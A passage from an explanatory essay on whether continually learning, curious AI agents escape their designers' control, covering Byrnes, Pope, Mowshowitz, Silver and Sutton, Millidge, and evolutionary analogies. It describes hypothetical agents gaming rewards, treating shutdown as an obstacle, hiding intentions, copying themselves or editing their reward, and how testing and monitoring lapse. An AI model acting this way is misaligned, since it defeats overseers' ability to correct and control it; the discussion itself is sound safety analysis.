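2. *Selection* keeps the variations that work better.
3. *Open-ended accumulation* builds new variations on top of the ones already kept.

Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data, because they proposed ideas, threw out those that didn't hold together and built on the rest. AI systems can do something similar in chess, where the rules determine who has won, and in formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. People can also do it in law, business and military strategy, which have no such checks, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense, and their judgement improves with practice. Byrnes compares evidence from experiments to fuel and this judgement to "the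 engine and steering wheel". If he is right, a designer who tracked an agent's progress by counting its experiments would miss whatever it had worked out by thinking.

The three ingredients together lead to self-generated distribution shift. Suppose the household robot tries several ways of moving a latch and keeps the one that works. It can now enter the garage, where it finds a drill and, after some practice, can use it. With the drill it can take apart and rebuild things that used to be fixed parts of its surroundings. Each skill puts the robot in new situations, where it learns the next skill, without any outside event changing the house. By the fourth or fifth step, the robot has options its makers never considered when they tested it.

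A curiosity reward encourages generation and rewards the agent for continuing, but it doesn't supply the other two ingredients. The agent that walked back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge kept producing surprises but built nothing on them. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available AI models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree, because they could revise what they knew only within a context window or during training. Agents that keep notes and skills between sessions have since loosened that limit, although the leading models still don't update their weights after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Subramani and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage in which Byrnes goes further and says he believes that language models cannot do this kind of open-ended learning at all. So on his view, the full argument applies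 to a kind of agent that nobody has released.

### When exploring stops paying

A small test environment can hide the problem, even from designers who measure carefully. One common curiosity reward counts how often the agent has visited a state (a distinguishable situation) and pays less each time:

β · r_curiosity = β/√N

Here N is the number of visits to a state, including the current one. Suppose that at each step the agent can either work, for a task reward of 1, or visit some state for the curiosity reward alone, and that it chooses whichever reward is larger. With β = 10, the curiosity reward is 10 on the first visit to a state, 5 on the fourth, 2 on the 25th and 1 on the 100th, which equals the reward for work. After that, work gives the agent more than another visit to that state would.

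In a closed world, exploration therefore ends. Exploring a test flat with 50 states can occupy the agent for at most 50 × 100 = 5,000 steps, and after that it only works. Designers who watched it for 10,000 steps would see it stop exploring and keep working, and might reasonably conclude that β = 10 was safe.

Now suppose that a new state appears every ten steps. If the agent visits each one ten times, it earns

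10 × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√10) ≈ 50

in ten steps, or about 5 a step. That is five times the pay for work, and it never falls, so the agent never goes back to work. With a slower supply the effect is weaker but still permanent. One new state every 1,000 steps would take the agent away from its task for about 100 steps in each 1,000, or a tenth of its time.

β is the same in all three cases. The difference lies in how fast new states appear, which the designers decide in a test flat and the agent can influence in the open world. An agent that was able to create new states, by rearranging furniture or writing programs, would earn a reward for creating them.

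The example is simplified. A real agent would look more than one step ahead, and designers choose what counts as a separate state, so a coarser definition would make new states rarer. Designers could also set β at 1 or below, so that even a first visit would earn no more reward than work, but they would lose the exploration they added the curiosity reward to get. Or they could lower β later, if they could still reach the agent and knew that β needed lowering.

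### Exploring without a curiosity reward

Even complete control over β might not be enough. Soares has argued separately that people confuse the drive of curiosity with the behaviour it produces in humans. An agent with almost any difficult aim needs to notice when it is confused, investigate, and build better theories. It can do this without a curiosity drive, because it has worked out that the knowledge will be useful. Similarly, an agent sent to fetch coffee can avoid a truck without fearing death, because it can't fetch the coffee if the truck hits it.

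Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, reaches a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning. An agent trained on task reward alone will learn to explore where exploring raises that reward, and only there. That depends on whether the environment holds anything worth discovering, whether the agent can remember what it finds, and whether it will last long enough to gain more reward from the knowledge than it gave up to get it.

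Suppose an agent with β = 0 earns 1 per step on a job of 1,000 steps. It could spend the first 50 steps on an experiment that earns nothing but has a 30% chance of showing it how to earn 1.5 per step from then on. Its expected total is 950 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 1,092.5 with the experiment and 1,000 without it, so the agent experiments. In a job of 10,000 steps, the same experiment would add about 1,440 to the expected total, and investigations that took much longer and gave up more reward would also be worthwhile. An agent that works for years therefore has more reason to investigate things than the same agent had in a short test. Byrnes makes a related point in *The technical alignment problem* (revised in 2026), where he lists gaining knowledge, gaining money and avoiding shutdown among the things that help with almost any long-term goal. He also thinks that a curiosity drive makes the safety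 problem worse.

This reasoning weakens control through β, but it also weakens the premise that what the agent learns is unrelated to what its designers want. An agent that explores only as a means would look for the neighbours' door code only if the code helped with its task, and it would stop investigating once learning more was no longer worth the effort. What it explored would then depend entirely on the task reward. Branwen suggests that a large fleet of robots that pooled its experience might not need curiosity in individual robots. Each robot could stick to one hypothesis until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared model would learn from both successes and failures. Developers could then leave out the curiosity reward. A possible reply is that a system has to become capable before it can plan its own exploration, and that a curiosity reward is an effective way to get it there.

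### How each means of control might lapse

Stephanie Chan, an AI researcher, offers the most practical support for the claim that designers cannot respond in time. In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, given at the CoLLAS conference in 2025 and updated the following year, she argues that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume a static model (Chan, 2026). Before a major release, developers test the model extensively and publish the results in a model card, which she compares to a nutrition label. The card goes out of date once the model changes, and repeating the tests continually would cost too much with current methods. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) likewise object that current evaluations treat AI systems as frozen at release and so ignore how their behaviour develops afterwards.

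Monitoring gets even harder when there are more models and they update more often. In one of Chan's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. That would produce 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 new versions a day. Cursor's team had a single central model that updated about every five hours, so it had to test roughly five versions a day. Chan's other scenario involves far more models, because half of the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Testing more often might also lead models to adapt to the tests, especially if the results fed back into their learning.

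New situations limit what testers can look for. According to Subramani and colleagues, an agent that has spent months in a job will have memories that build on one another, and testers could hardly reproduce that history before release. The teams that explained odd behaviour in video games knew the games, but if an agent invented a new method in chemistry, its supervisors might be unable to tell a useful detour from the start of something harmful.

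Changing the reward takes time to affect behavior, because many agents choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, not the reward itself. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they have learned to judge taking it as a bad plan, even though it would be rewarding. Some addicts even take medicine that removes the reward. The reward corrects an agent's estimate after the agent carries out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function.

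After months in different homes, copies of a robot no longer share a starting point for comparing an old reward with a new one, and a change that improves one copy may make another worse. Chan adds that the reinforcement learning that gives a model its desired behaviour is a massive and expensive part of training that developers can't keep repeating.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, have proposed letting users adjust the reward. A user might ask for help with fitness, and a neural network would build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, then revise it according to how satisfied the user was. Byrnes replies that the agent could earn more reward by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. He accepts that what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop" works well today. In that loop, developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off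 if they don't like the result, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He expects the loop to fail once agents plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. Such an agent might hide its intentions until its developers could no longer stop it. This version of the argument, in which the agent resists correction, rests on reasoning about future systems.

Deployment most directly removes developers' control over the agent's surroundings. During training, they can remove harmful examples from the data and add lessons in good conduct. Subramani and colleagues suggest thinking of deployment as a new stage of training, in which the agent learns whatever makes it successful at its assigned job. They compare the agent to people, who can become less honest about their time when paid by the billable hour, or better at manipulating others when they work in sales. If many copies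 share their memories, what one learns in a bad environment can spread to the rest, including copies whose owners were careful.

The direct evidence for this comes from weaker forms of learning. Chan cites a finding that fine-tuning a language model (giving it a further round of training) on harmless, commonly used data can weaken its safety training. Updates can therefore undo earlier work unintentionally, although the developers in such cases still decide when to update. Chan doesn't regard the problem as hopeless. Some methods, such as classifiers that screen a model's outputs, work while the model is in use, but nobody had yet applied them to continual learning, and she thinks they will probably not be enough.

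How much control developers lose also depends on how the agent learns. Subramani and colleagues distinguish updates that are bounded and legible from updates that are neither. Bounded, legible updates keep the agent from drifting arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developers tested, and people can read what it has stored and remove it. The other kind has no such limit, and developers cannot easily read what the agent has learned. They think it somewhat unlikely that companies will release agents of this second kind to the general public, but they expect open-source versions to appear, and competition might then push companies to follow. They also think companies may keep such agents for internal use on the hardest problems, such as cancer research, where an agent would have to learn things nobody could have put into its training.

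## The case that designers keep control

Critics of this argument dispute its last premise, that designers cannot correct the agent in time. Few of them deny that an agent which keeps learning will surprise its designers. Their case, like the argument it answers, rests mostly on reasoning rather than empirical evidence. Part of it is about how companies train language models, and part is about agents that nobody has built yet. The critics mention curiosity rewards only in passing.

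### Pope's three conditions

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that people slipped out of natural selection's control for reasons peculiar to evolution, chiefly that culture suddenly let each generation keep much of what the last one had learned. To get the same result in the same way, developers would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an inner learner whose objective includes nothing about human values or aims.
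2. Give it billions of times more optimisation power (roughly, the amount of trial, error and adjustment towards a goal) than the outer process has.
3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

Pope thinks no sane developer would do this. He compares such a developer to a carmaker that uses armed landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers have nothing to learn from that because none of them was going to use landmines.

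Pope had ordinary AI training in mind, but a curious agent that keeps learning after release comes closer to his conditions. A pure curiosity reward meets the first condition by definition, because a formula for prediction error has no term for what anybody wants. A reward that combines curiosity with a task is harder to classify. Pope says that the brain's objective does not mention genetic fitness, although hunger and pain plainly served it. By that standard, a reward for clean floors may not count as mentioning the owner's wishes either.

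Whether the agent meets the third condition depends on how its makers deploy it. Natural selection does not stop a person who starts learning something useless for reproduction. When Composer learned to dodge its penalties, Cursor's team was able to intervene because every update passed through the company. A robot that learned by itself in a customer's home, with no connection to its maker, would fully meet the condition.

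The second condition is quantitative, and whether a system meets it depends on which updates one counts. Pope's rule of thumb is to look for a part of the system that updates about a billion times as often as the outer process. Suppose a household robot updates itself ten times a second and its makers adjust its reward once a week. It makes 10 × 604,800 ≈ 6 million updates between adjustments, far fewer than a billion. But a thousand such robots that pooled their learning would make 6 billion, so an ordinary product could reach Pope's figure.

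Pope would object that developers don't divide computing power so unevenly, because doing so is wasteful. He cites a method that nested one learning loop inside another and used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance. This is a good reason to expect developers to balance computation between the two loops during training. After release, though, the inner loop's share would grow with every robot sold, without anyone deciding to increase it.

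Counting updates also gives them all equal weight. An engineer who reads the logs and rewrites the reward may change the robot's behavior more in an afternoon than the robot does in a million small updates. Natural selection has no engineer to make such a correction. The ratio of updates therefore matters less than how much each of the designers' corrections can change.

### Mowshowitz's reply and Pope's answer

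Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied to Pope's essay after it won first prize in a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He argued that the three conditions are much stricter than the danger requires. In his view, an inner learner is just as dangerous if nobody meant to create it. It doesn't need billions of times more power than the outer process if it is better at the things that matter, and supervision only has to be too weak, not absent. Mowshowitz points out that survival and fertility still act on human culture, and that they held it in check better when culture changed slowly. On the hubcaps, he replies that if a company that used landmines had come to dominate the car market, that would be evidence about whether to trust carmakers.

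Pope answered that Mowshowitz had mistaken the purpose of the list, which sets out the conditions needed to repeat the human case by the same mechanism. AI systems might go wrong by some other mechanism, and Pope claims only that human history gives no reason to expect it.

He put this in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of learning processes makes inner learners break away, and let H be what happened to humans. By Bayes' rule,

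P(G | H) = P(H | G) · P(G) / [P(H | G) · P(G) + P(H | not G) · P(not G)]

Pope takes Soares to believe that H was almost certain if G is true and almost impossible otherwise, which would make human history strong evidence for G. Someone who gave G a 20% chance beforehand, and H a 1% chance without G, should then raise the probability of G to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 96%. Pope thinks H was almost certain either way, because evolution's odd arrangement of brains and culture would have produced it without any general tendency. Both likelihoods are then close to 1, so the probability of G stays at about 20%.

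Mowshowitz agreed that people should stop citing evolution and discuss the mechanisms directly if evolution's own peculiarities guaranteed the outcome. But he didn't agree that they had, and he thought one case could inform another without such a close match. Byrnes's story of Ev puts programmers in evolution's place. Pope has also rejected that version of the analogy, because programmers choose their methods for quite different reasons.

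One of Pope's points is weaker when the agent keeps learning. He says that each person learns afresh from birth, so people today and people 100,000 years ago are separate training runs on different data, rather than one system trained in one environment and deployed in another. It is therefore unsurprising that they behave differently. A model with static weights differs from humans in this respect, but an agent that keeps learning in a customer's home is also training on different data, so the difference is smaller. Mowshowitz raised a similar objection, asking why anyone should be reassured if the result depends entirely on the inner learner and the data it happens to encounter.

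### The route that Pope calls riskier

Pope accepts that AI abilities could still jump if AI systems take over AI research or seek out training data that teaches them useful skills. In the second case, for example, a system might run its own fast cycle of biological experiments and learn from the results. A curiosity reward encourages something close to this search for useful data.

He considers it "riskier" than the first, since it allows strange feedback loops that could lead a system away from human values. Models also get their goals much more from their data than from their architecture. He still expects the risks to be manageable. Training a model to do something in a given situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. Current models also learn from an enormous variety of internet text, and alignment methods would not work as well as they do if any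 part of that text could easily wreck them. He is less confident about the effects of many rounds of models learning from earlier models' output.

The argument depends largely on what counts as "similar". As Pope says, when the household robot gets better at moving latches, it probably becomes more inclined to move other latches. But by the time it has found the drill and learned to take the furniture apart, its situation may be unlike any in which its makers rewarded or punished it. We can't learn much about this from models trained on text that developers collected in advance, because those models had no part in choosing the text.

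On AI that does AI research, Pope lists eight methods of aligning language models and eleven recent technical advances, and expects none of the 88 possible pairs to clash disastrously. He thinks some pairs would need ordinary engineering work, while methods that rely on a model's internal structure might have to change more. He reports no tests of the pairs, but urges people to start running them. Mowshowitz objects that the advances are all of a similar size, so they cannot show what a much bigger one would do. Developers could similarly test a curious agent by aligning it, letting it learn by itself for a while, and measuring how much of the alignment was left.

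### Continual learning as a safety measure

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton treat learning after release as a partial remedy. They worry about systems that cannot change, which may not detect that a machine has broken down or that a pandemic has altered how people live, and so carry on as before. An agent that learns from experience could adapt, and might also detect that its behaviour was upsetting people and stop.

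Their proposal for user-adjusted rewards has two levels. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of the signals that the agent can measure, x₁ to x_k, such as its user's fitness data:

r_θ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_k x_k

The agent learns to increase r_θ at the lower level, while the system adjusts the weights θ at the upper level to increase the user's reported satisfaction. Silver and Sutton would use a neural network, which could combine the signals in more complicated ways, but the two levels would still have the same roles. A little human feedback then guides a lot of learning that the agent does on its own.

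Curiosity could be one of the signals, with weight β, although they don't develop this idea. The user's complaints would lower β. That would help with the robot whose curiosity reward grew to equal its task reward in a new home. If its rummaging annoyed the owner, β would fall, while the same model of robot in a more tolerant household could keep exploring.

The proposal asks people to judge results, which is easier than judging plans. In Silver and Sutton's example, a user who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to predict. They want agents to find strategies that experts would have rejected in advance. This is compatible with user control as long as the user can tell afterwards that something went wrong.

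They apply the idea to the thought experiment of an AI that makes paperclips until it has consumed the Earth's resources. They argue that signs of human concern would change the reward long before that, much as people revise the targets they set for each other when someone starts gaming them. They offer "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and they admit that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own. Such agents may also be harder to interpret if they stop reasoning in human terms.

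### Byrnes's objection to correctable rewards

Byrnes's reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, focuses on the feedback. The upper level can observe only reports of satisfaction, which the agent can influence. If the user's distress lowers the reward, the agent can increase its reward by helping the user or by making the user unable to show distress. An agent with the goal of teaching someone Spanish over five years could copy itself, raise money around the world to spend on tutors, and finally bribe the examiner.

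Byrnes thinks adjusting the weights doesn't help if every setting leads a very capable agent to do something terrible. He calls the range of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit", in which users could keep changing the settings without finding a safe one. Silver has said in an interview that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes is glad that Silver sees the problem but finds nothing in the proposal that solves it.

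His objection is weaker for the agents that exist now. He expects developers to be able to train lying and cheating out of today's reasoning models, just as they train them to get mathematics right, because both kinds of failure are easy to detect. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits was a mild case of gaming a reward, and the team found and fixed it. But he warns that such fixes could mislead developers. If an agent tried and failed to hide dangerous behaviour, they would train away the visible sign, think they had solved the problem and build a more capable agent, without knowing whether they had removed the motive.

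Shorter-term goals might help, since an agent rewarded for the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to take over anything. Byrnes grants this, but such an agent couldn't make long-term plans, which is a large part of what Silver and Sutton want from it. He notes that researchers at Google DeepMind, where Silver then worked, have studied a method called MONA that discourages long-range strategies people don't understand. Silver and Sutton, however, count discovering such strategies as a benefit.

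### The natural brake

Silver and Sutton also expect the physical world to slow these agents down. However quickly an AI designs a new drug, the trials still take time. Pope similarly doubts that a system can go far in a new field without collecting new data from it. If the agent has to wait for results, its supervisors have time to check what it is doing.

How much time designers have to steer an agent depends on the subject it is learning. AlphaProof, an AI mathematician that Silver and Sutton cite as an early success, began with about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work. It then generated 100 million more by trying steps in a program that checks proofs, without having to wait for results from a laboratory or a patient. A curious agent that writes and runs software would also get its results in seconds.

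Physical work slows an agent's learning, but this delay can shrink when many agents share what they learn. A thousand household robots that do so gain nearly three years of experience in a single day. They could try a thousand ways of opening a door at once, though they couldn't shorten a five-year drug trial this way. Any delay that remains helps designers only if they use it to check the agent.

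### Millidge on judging and doing

Users can correct an agent only if they can recognise a bad result. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that judging results is easier to learn than producing them, and so should carry over better to new situations. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and expects an agent's values to keep up with its skills.

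He starts with the observation that developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores its answers. The reward model can be a small addition to a large network, sometimes a single layer, and it works well without much effort. Language models also judge ethical cases about as well as people do, since they are trained on a great deal of human writing about right and wrong. More generally, recognizing success is easier than achieving it. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want, and can tell when they haven't got it, years before they are good at getting it.

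If he is right, designers could teach an agent once to recognise good outcomes, and it could use that judgement to guide whatever it learns later. The household robot would not need a rule about drills, because it would recognise that a dismantled bookcase would make the owner unhappy and put the drill down.

In his exchange with Mowshowitz, Pope describes self-improvement as a cycle in which a model produces many attempts, a judge picks the better ones, and the model trains on those. The cycle works only while the judge can tell better from worse. Chess and formal mathematics have a reliable judge. In most important fields, Pope says, no such judge exists, and the scores eventually stop tracking real quality. This supports the optimists because it limits how quickly an agent can improve by itself, but it also suggests that judging is often difficult, which is a problem for Millidge. Showing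 that a program has no security holes, for instance, can be harder than writing the program.

Millidge's most practical suggestion is caution: an agent that is unsure whether something is good should assume that it is bad. A curiosity reward pulls the other way. Suppose the agent's judge gives an action an expected value μ with uncertainty σ, and the designers subtract k for each unit of uncertainty, while curiosity adds β for each unit. The total is

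μ − kσ + βσ = μ + (β − k)σ

With k = 2 and β = 0.5, the agent loses 1.5 for each unit of uncertainty, so it avoids what it doesn't understand. If the values are swapped, it gains 1.5 per unit and seeks out what it doesn't understand. Designers can avoid some of this conflict by separating uncertainty about what the agent will find from uncertainty about whether its actions will do harm. The robot may have no idea what is in a kitchen drawer and still be fairly sure that opening it will do no harm. In his essay, Millidge acknowledges that caution often has a downside for an exploring agent, but he thinks it is sensible for a powerful AI, which should not explore far in questions of value.

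### Whether early values last

An agent can understand what people value without caring about it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts that training favours simple solutions and that this helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations. The essay argues that it helps less with behaviour in line with human values, and it doesn't attribute the failure to confusion about what the supervisors want. An agent could judge correctly that the owner would hate to see the bookcase in pieces and take it apart anyway.

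Millidge says he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error, and he warns that an agent trained hard against a much weaker reward model may find its blind spots. Byrnes argues that a language model learns by imitating human text, so it can pick up human decency along with human knowledge. A reinforcement learner that watches people learns what they do and want, but adopts their wishes only if its reward gives it a reason to. By this account, Millidge's evidence applies to curious agents built on language models, and much less to agents that learn mainly from reward. Byrnes also argues, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), that designers will write the rewards for these agents in code, where they can't simply ask for kindness.

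Recent experiments on language models give mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on made-up documents about how an AI should behave, then on the usual examples of good conduct. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents had come first. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents. So values taught early can shape what a model learns from later training, and Millidge's argument depends on this.

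OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less encouraging test of a related method. The early documents affected the model's behaviour in situations close to those they covered, but the effect faded as the situations became less familiar. In more realistic tests of chat and agent work, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored similarly to one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The researchers call these results preliminary and think other versions of the method may do better. In both projects, developers chose the training material, and neither project tested an agent that later chose its own.

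In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes agrees that if an AI is "robustly motivated to be obedient", the motive can guide it through a wide range of situations. He doubts that the motive will be that robust in an agent whose discoveries keep changing its concepts and the actions open to it. Once a robot taught to leave private things alone can read the electrical signals in the walls, it has to decide whether those signals are private, and it may decide several such questions before anyone asks about them.

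### Where the two sides part

The optimists tend to picture people, or trusted AI systems, correcting the agent as it learns. Byrnes has said that the problem he describes would disappear if supervisors shared the AI's concepts, powers and ways of thinking at every step and continually realigned it, but he calls that assumption dubious. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* also treats the amount of supervision as the central issue. The disagreement depends on four practical questions.

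**Can a slower process steer a faster one?** Let v be the rate at which an agent's behaviour moves away from what its designers want, T the time they take to notice and correct it, and m the distance it can move before it does damage that they can't repair. They keep control while

v · T < m

An agent can update itself millions of times a day and stay within this limit if the updates only make it better at folding towels. Pope's view implies that v will usually be small. Byrnes expects v to jump when a new skill gives the agent new options, and m to shrink as agents become more capable.

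**Detecting drift in time.** Silver and Sutton rely on users to notice bad results. Users would notice a burnt cake, but they are much less likely to notice that a robot that keeps the floor clean is also learning the neighbours' door code. Designers might use other AI systems to monitor an agent as fast as it acts, but *Foom & Doom 2* argues that this is unlikely to help with the kind of agent Byrnes expects next.

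Correcting rewards by trial and error works only if somebody can still try again after each error. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would remove a bad habit from a robot's weights, along with anything useful it had learned since. It would not undo the leak if the robot had already sent someone a door code.

**Can designers limit the agent's surroundings?** Limits on the agent's surroundings would be enough for Pope's case if they held, because his third condition would then fail. Silver and Sutton want agents to act freely in the world because they expect agents to learn things there that people don't know. A locked garage would have kept the household robot away from the drill, but it would also have kept the robot from anything useful it might have learned there. Byrnes thinks such restrictions are a poor plan against an agent that is trying to get out, since it would keep getting more inventive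 at evading them.

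## What human evolution shows when learning outpaces selection

Yudkowsky attributes the outcome of human evolution mainly to technology changing people's lives faster than natural selection could change people. Researchers have measured how fast culture and biology each change, but whether the difference explains that outcome is a matter of interpretation. The question matters more for AI, because an agent will nearly always learn faster than its designers can correct it.

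### Measured rates of cultural and biological change

Perreault (2012, *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*) compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Earlier evidence was anecdotal and mixed. For example, Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while Galápagos finches change measurably from year to year. Perreault took the artefact rates from archaeological reports of measurements such as arrowhead length, cooking pot thickness and pit house depth. He took the animal rates from living and fossil populations, leaving out animals in laboratories or in places that people had disturbed.

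He measured both in darwins, a unit of proportional change:

rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. A pot wall that thickens by 1% in a year changes at about 10,000 darwins.

The average rates were 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but these averages mean little because measured rates fall as the interval grows. If pots thicken for ten years and then thin by the same amount over the next ten, a measurement over ten years shows fast change and one over twenty shows none. Perreault therefore fitted a line relating rate to interval for each group and compared the lines at the same interval.

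| Interval | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in artefacts | Artefact rate divided by animal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| One year | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% | 5.7 |

In terms of total change after t years, his lines work out at roughly:

animals: ln(x₂/x₁) = 0.015 · t^0.21
artefacts: ln(x₂/x₁) = 0.022 · t^0.40

Both kinds of change slow down over time, but artefact change slows less, so the gap widens. The gap is also wider for humans than the table suggests, because many of the fast animal rates come from species that live for months, and natural selection can't act on people that quickly. When Perreault recalculated the rates per generation, counting 20 years for humans and leaving out fossils, artefacts changed faster at every interval.

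A later study seemed to close the gap between the rates of cultural and biological change. Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues examined 17,094 hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from a British medical journal. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they tracked traits such as loud guitars and engine power over roughly half a century and found that these changed at about the same pace as Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. Biologists had studied those animals hoping to see evolution happen, so they were among the fastest known cases. Leroi thinks audiences like what is familiar, so fashions fluctuate around a slowly moving average.

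Perreault replied, in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), that these animals have generations of about a year, while the useful comparison is with a species whose generations are as long as ours. Leroi agreed that even his slowest-changing cultural objects evolved faster than human biology. Both researchers therefore think human culture outpaces natural selection on humans, but their studies don't establish how large the gap can get. Leroi's team had no data on computers, which he expected would have evolved very fast. Perreault suspects that archaeologists miss sudden changes because they often can't tell them from the arrival of new people.

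### Falling birth rates

Family size is a better test than arrowhead size because selection acts on it directly. In many countries, birth rates have fallen within two or three generations, often below the level that keeps a population stable. The drives behind reproduction can hardly have changed in that time. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that sex is pleasurable even when it can't produce a child, and that people have no inborn disgust at condoms. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* gives the similar example of human taste buds, which suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but which people now use in a world of cheap chocolate.

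Biologists use the breeder's equation to estimate how quickly selection can respond to such a change:

R = h² · S

R is the change in a trait's average in a population from one generation to the next. S is the average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for everybody. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that children inherit through their genes. When the trait is family size, S equals the variance divided by the mean.

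Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average family has 2 children, the variance is 2 and h² is 0.1. Then S = 2/2 = 1, and selection raises the average by 0.1 children per generation. If contraception and new customs had cut the average from 5 to 2 in three generations, selection would need 30 generations to reverse the fall, or 750 years at 25 years per generation.

Selection would eventually reverse the fall in fertility if everything else stayed the same for 750 years. Commenters on Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) disagree about whether this will happen. One expects groups that have more children to outnumber the rest, which would correct the fall. Another replies that customs now spread between groups faster than selection can work, and that no community is entirely immune to them. In the example, selection falls further behind whenever custom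 lowers the average by more than 0.1 in a generation.

### What the fall in birth rates means

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates several claims that people conflate when they argue about this. The most modest is that people don't literally aim at genetic fitness and often give some of it up for other things. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves their fitness better, without making them less desirable as mates. He would refuse, and he expects most people would too. He also doubts that parents who love their children care whether those children have genomes.

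Soares's stronger claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. People do care about having children, which is close to fitness, but two similar aims can lead to very different actions once somebody has the power to pursue them to extremes. Soares accepts that this claim is more open to argument than the modest one.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, disputes the starting point. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour, which is controlled by one gene. The light version starts at 60% of the gene's copies. He breeds all 36 light moths, 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones, which raises the light version's share to 67.5%. Biologists could calculate a fitness of 45 for the light version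 and 32.5 for the dark one. But he was selecting for lightness, and these figures only measure how strongly. Sotala argues that selection in nature also favours particular traits at particular times, so nobody should expect it to produce minds that aim at fitness itself.

One commenter replied that the moths' natural surroundings favour a colour because it helps them survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better description of what nature selects for than any one colour. Breeding is different because a breeder can choose the colour first.

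Sotala also argues that people still want what selection shaped them to want. Besides the desire for sex, they have separate desires to have children and to look after them, and all of these have always competed with other desires. People also limited family size long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, generally have fewer than farmers, who can put them to work. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to forager habits. If so, the old desires are still producing the kind of behaviour they did when children were a burden. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any.

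Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, goes further and calls human evolution a success. There are about 8 billion people and perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees. Cannell scores a typical great ape species at 1 and humans at more than 10,000. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, he argues, we would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out. He concedes that we could only ask the question in a world where our own ancestors survived. Some people consciously want many descendants, and their genes would become more common if everyone else stopped having children.

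Cannell's critics say he is counting the wrong thing, because selection within a species favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. One critic imagines a gene that helps its carriers a little but slightly harms every member of the species, carriers included. The gene would spread to everyone, even if the species then went extinct. As *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* puts the objection, people fail to maximise their genes' share despite having the means, and often know it. Cannell replies that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure and that his argument doesn't depend on exactly which measure is used.

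Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, defines selection even more broadly, as favouring whatever tends to exist, including ideas and tools as well as genes. She thinks humans have a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other stars. One reply is that survival helps with almost any goal, so a species that survives may be pursuing almost anything.

The choice of measure matters to a designer. Suppose a company sold 100 million household robots that neglected the floors and spent their days investigating the plumbing. By a measure like Cannell's, the design would have succeeded because so many copies existed, but the customers would disagree. In the same dialogue, somebody asked Cannell whether he would call it an alignment success if a superintelligent AI cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible.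 Most people care little about that, so a future that depended on such an AI would be a gamble, even if evolution did well by its own standard.

### Influence over drives and over their results

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the drives that an outer loop installs from the results those drives produce. In rough form:

behaviour = f(drives, surroundings)

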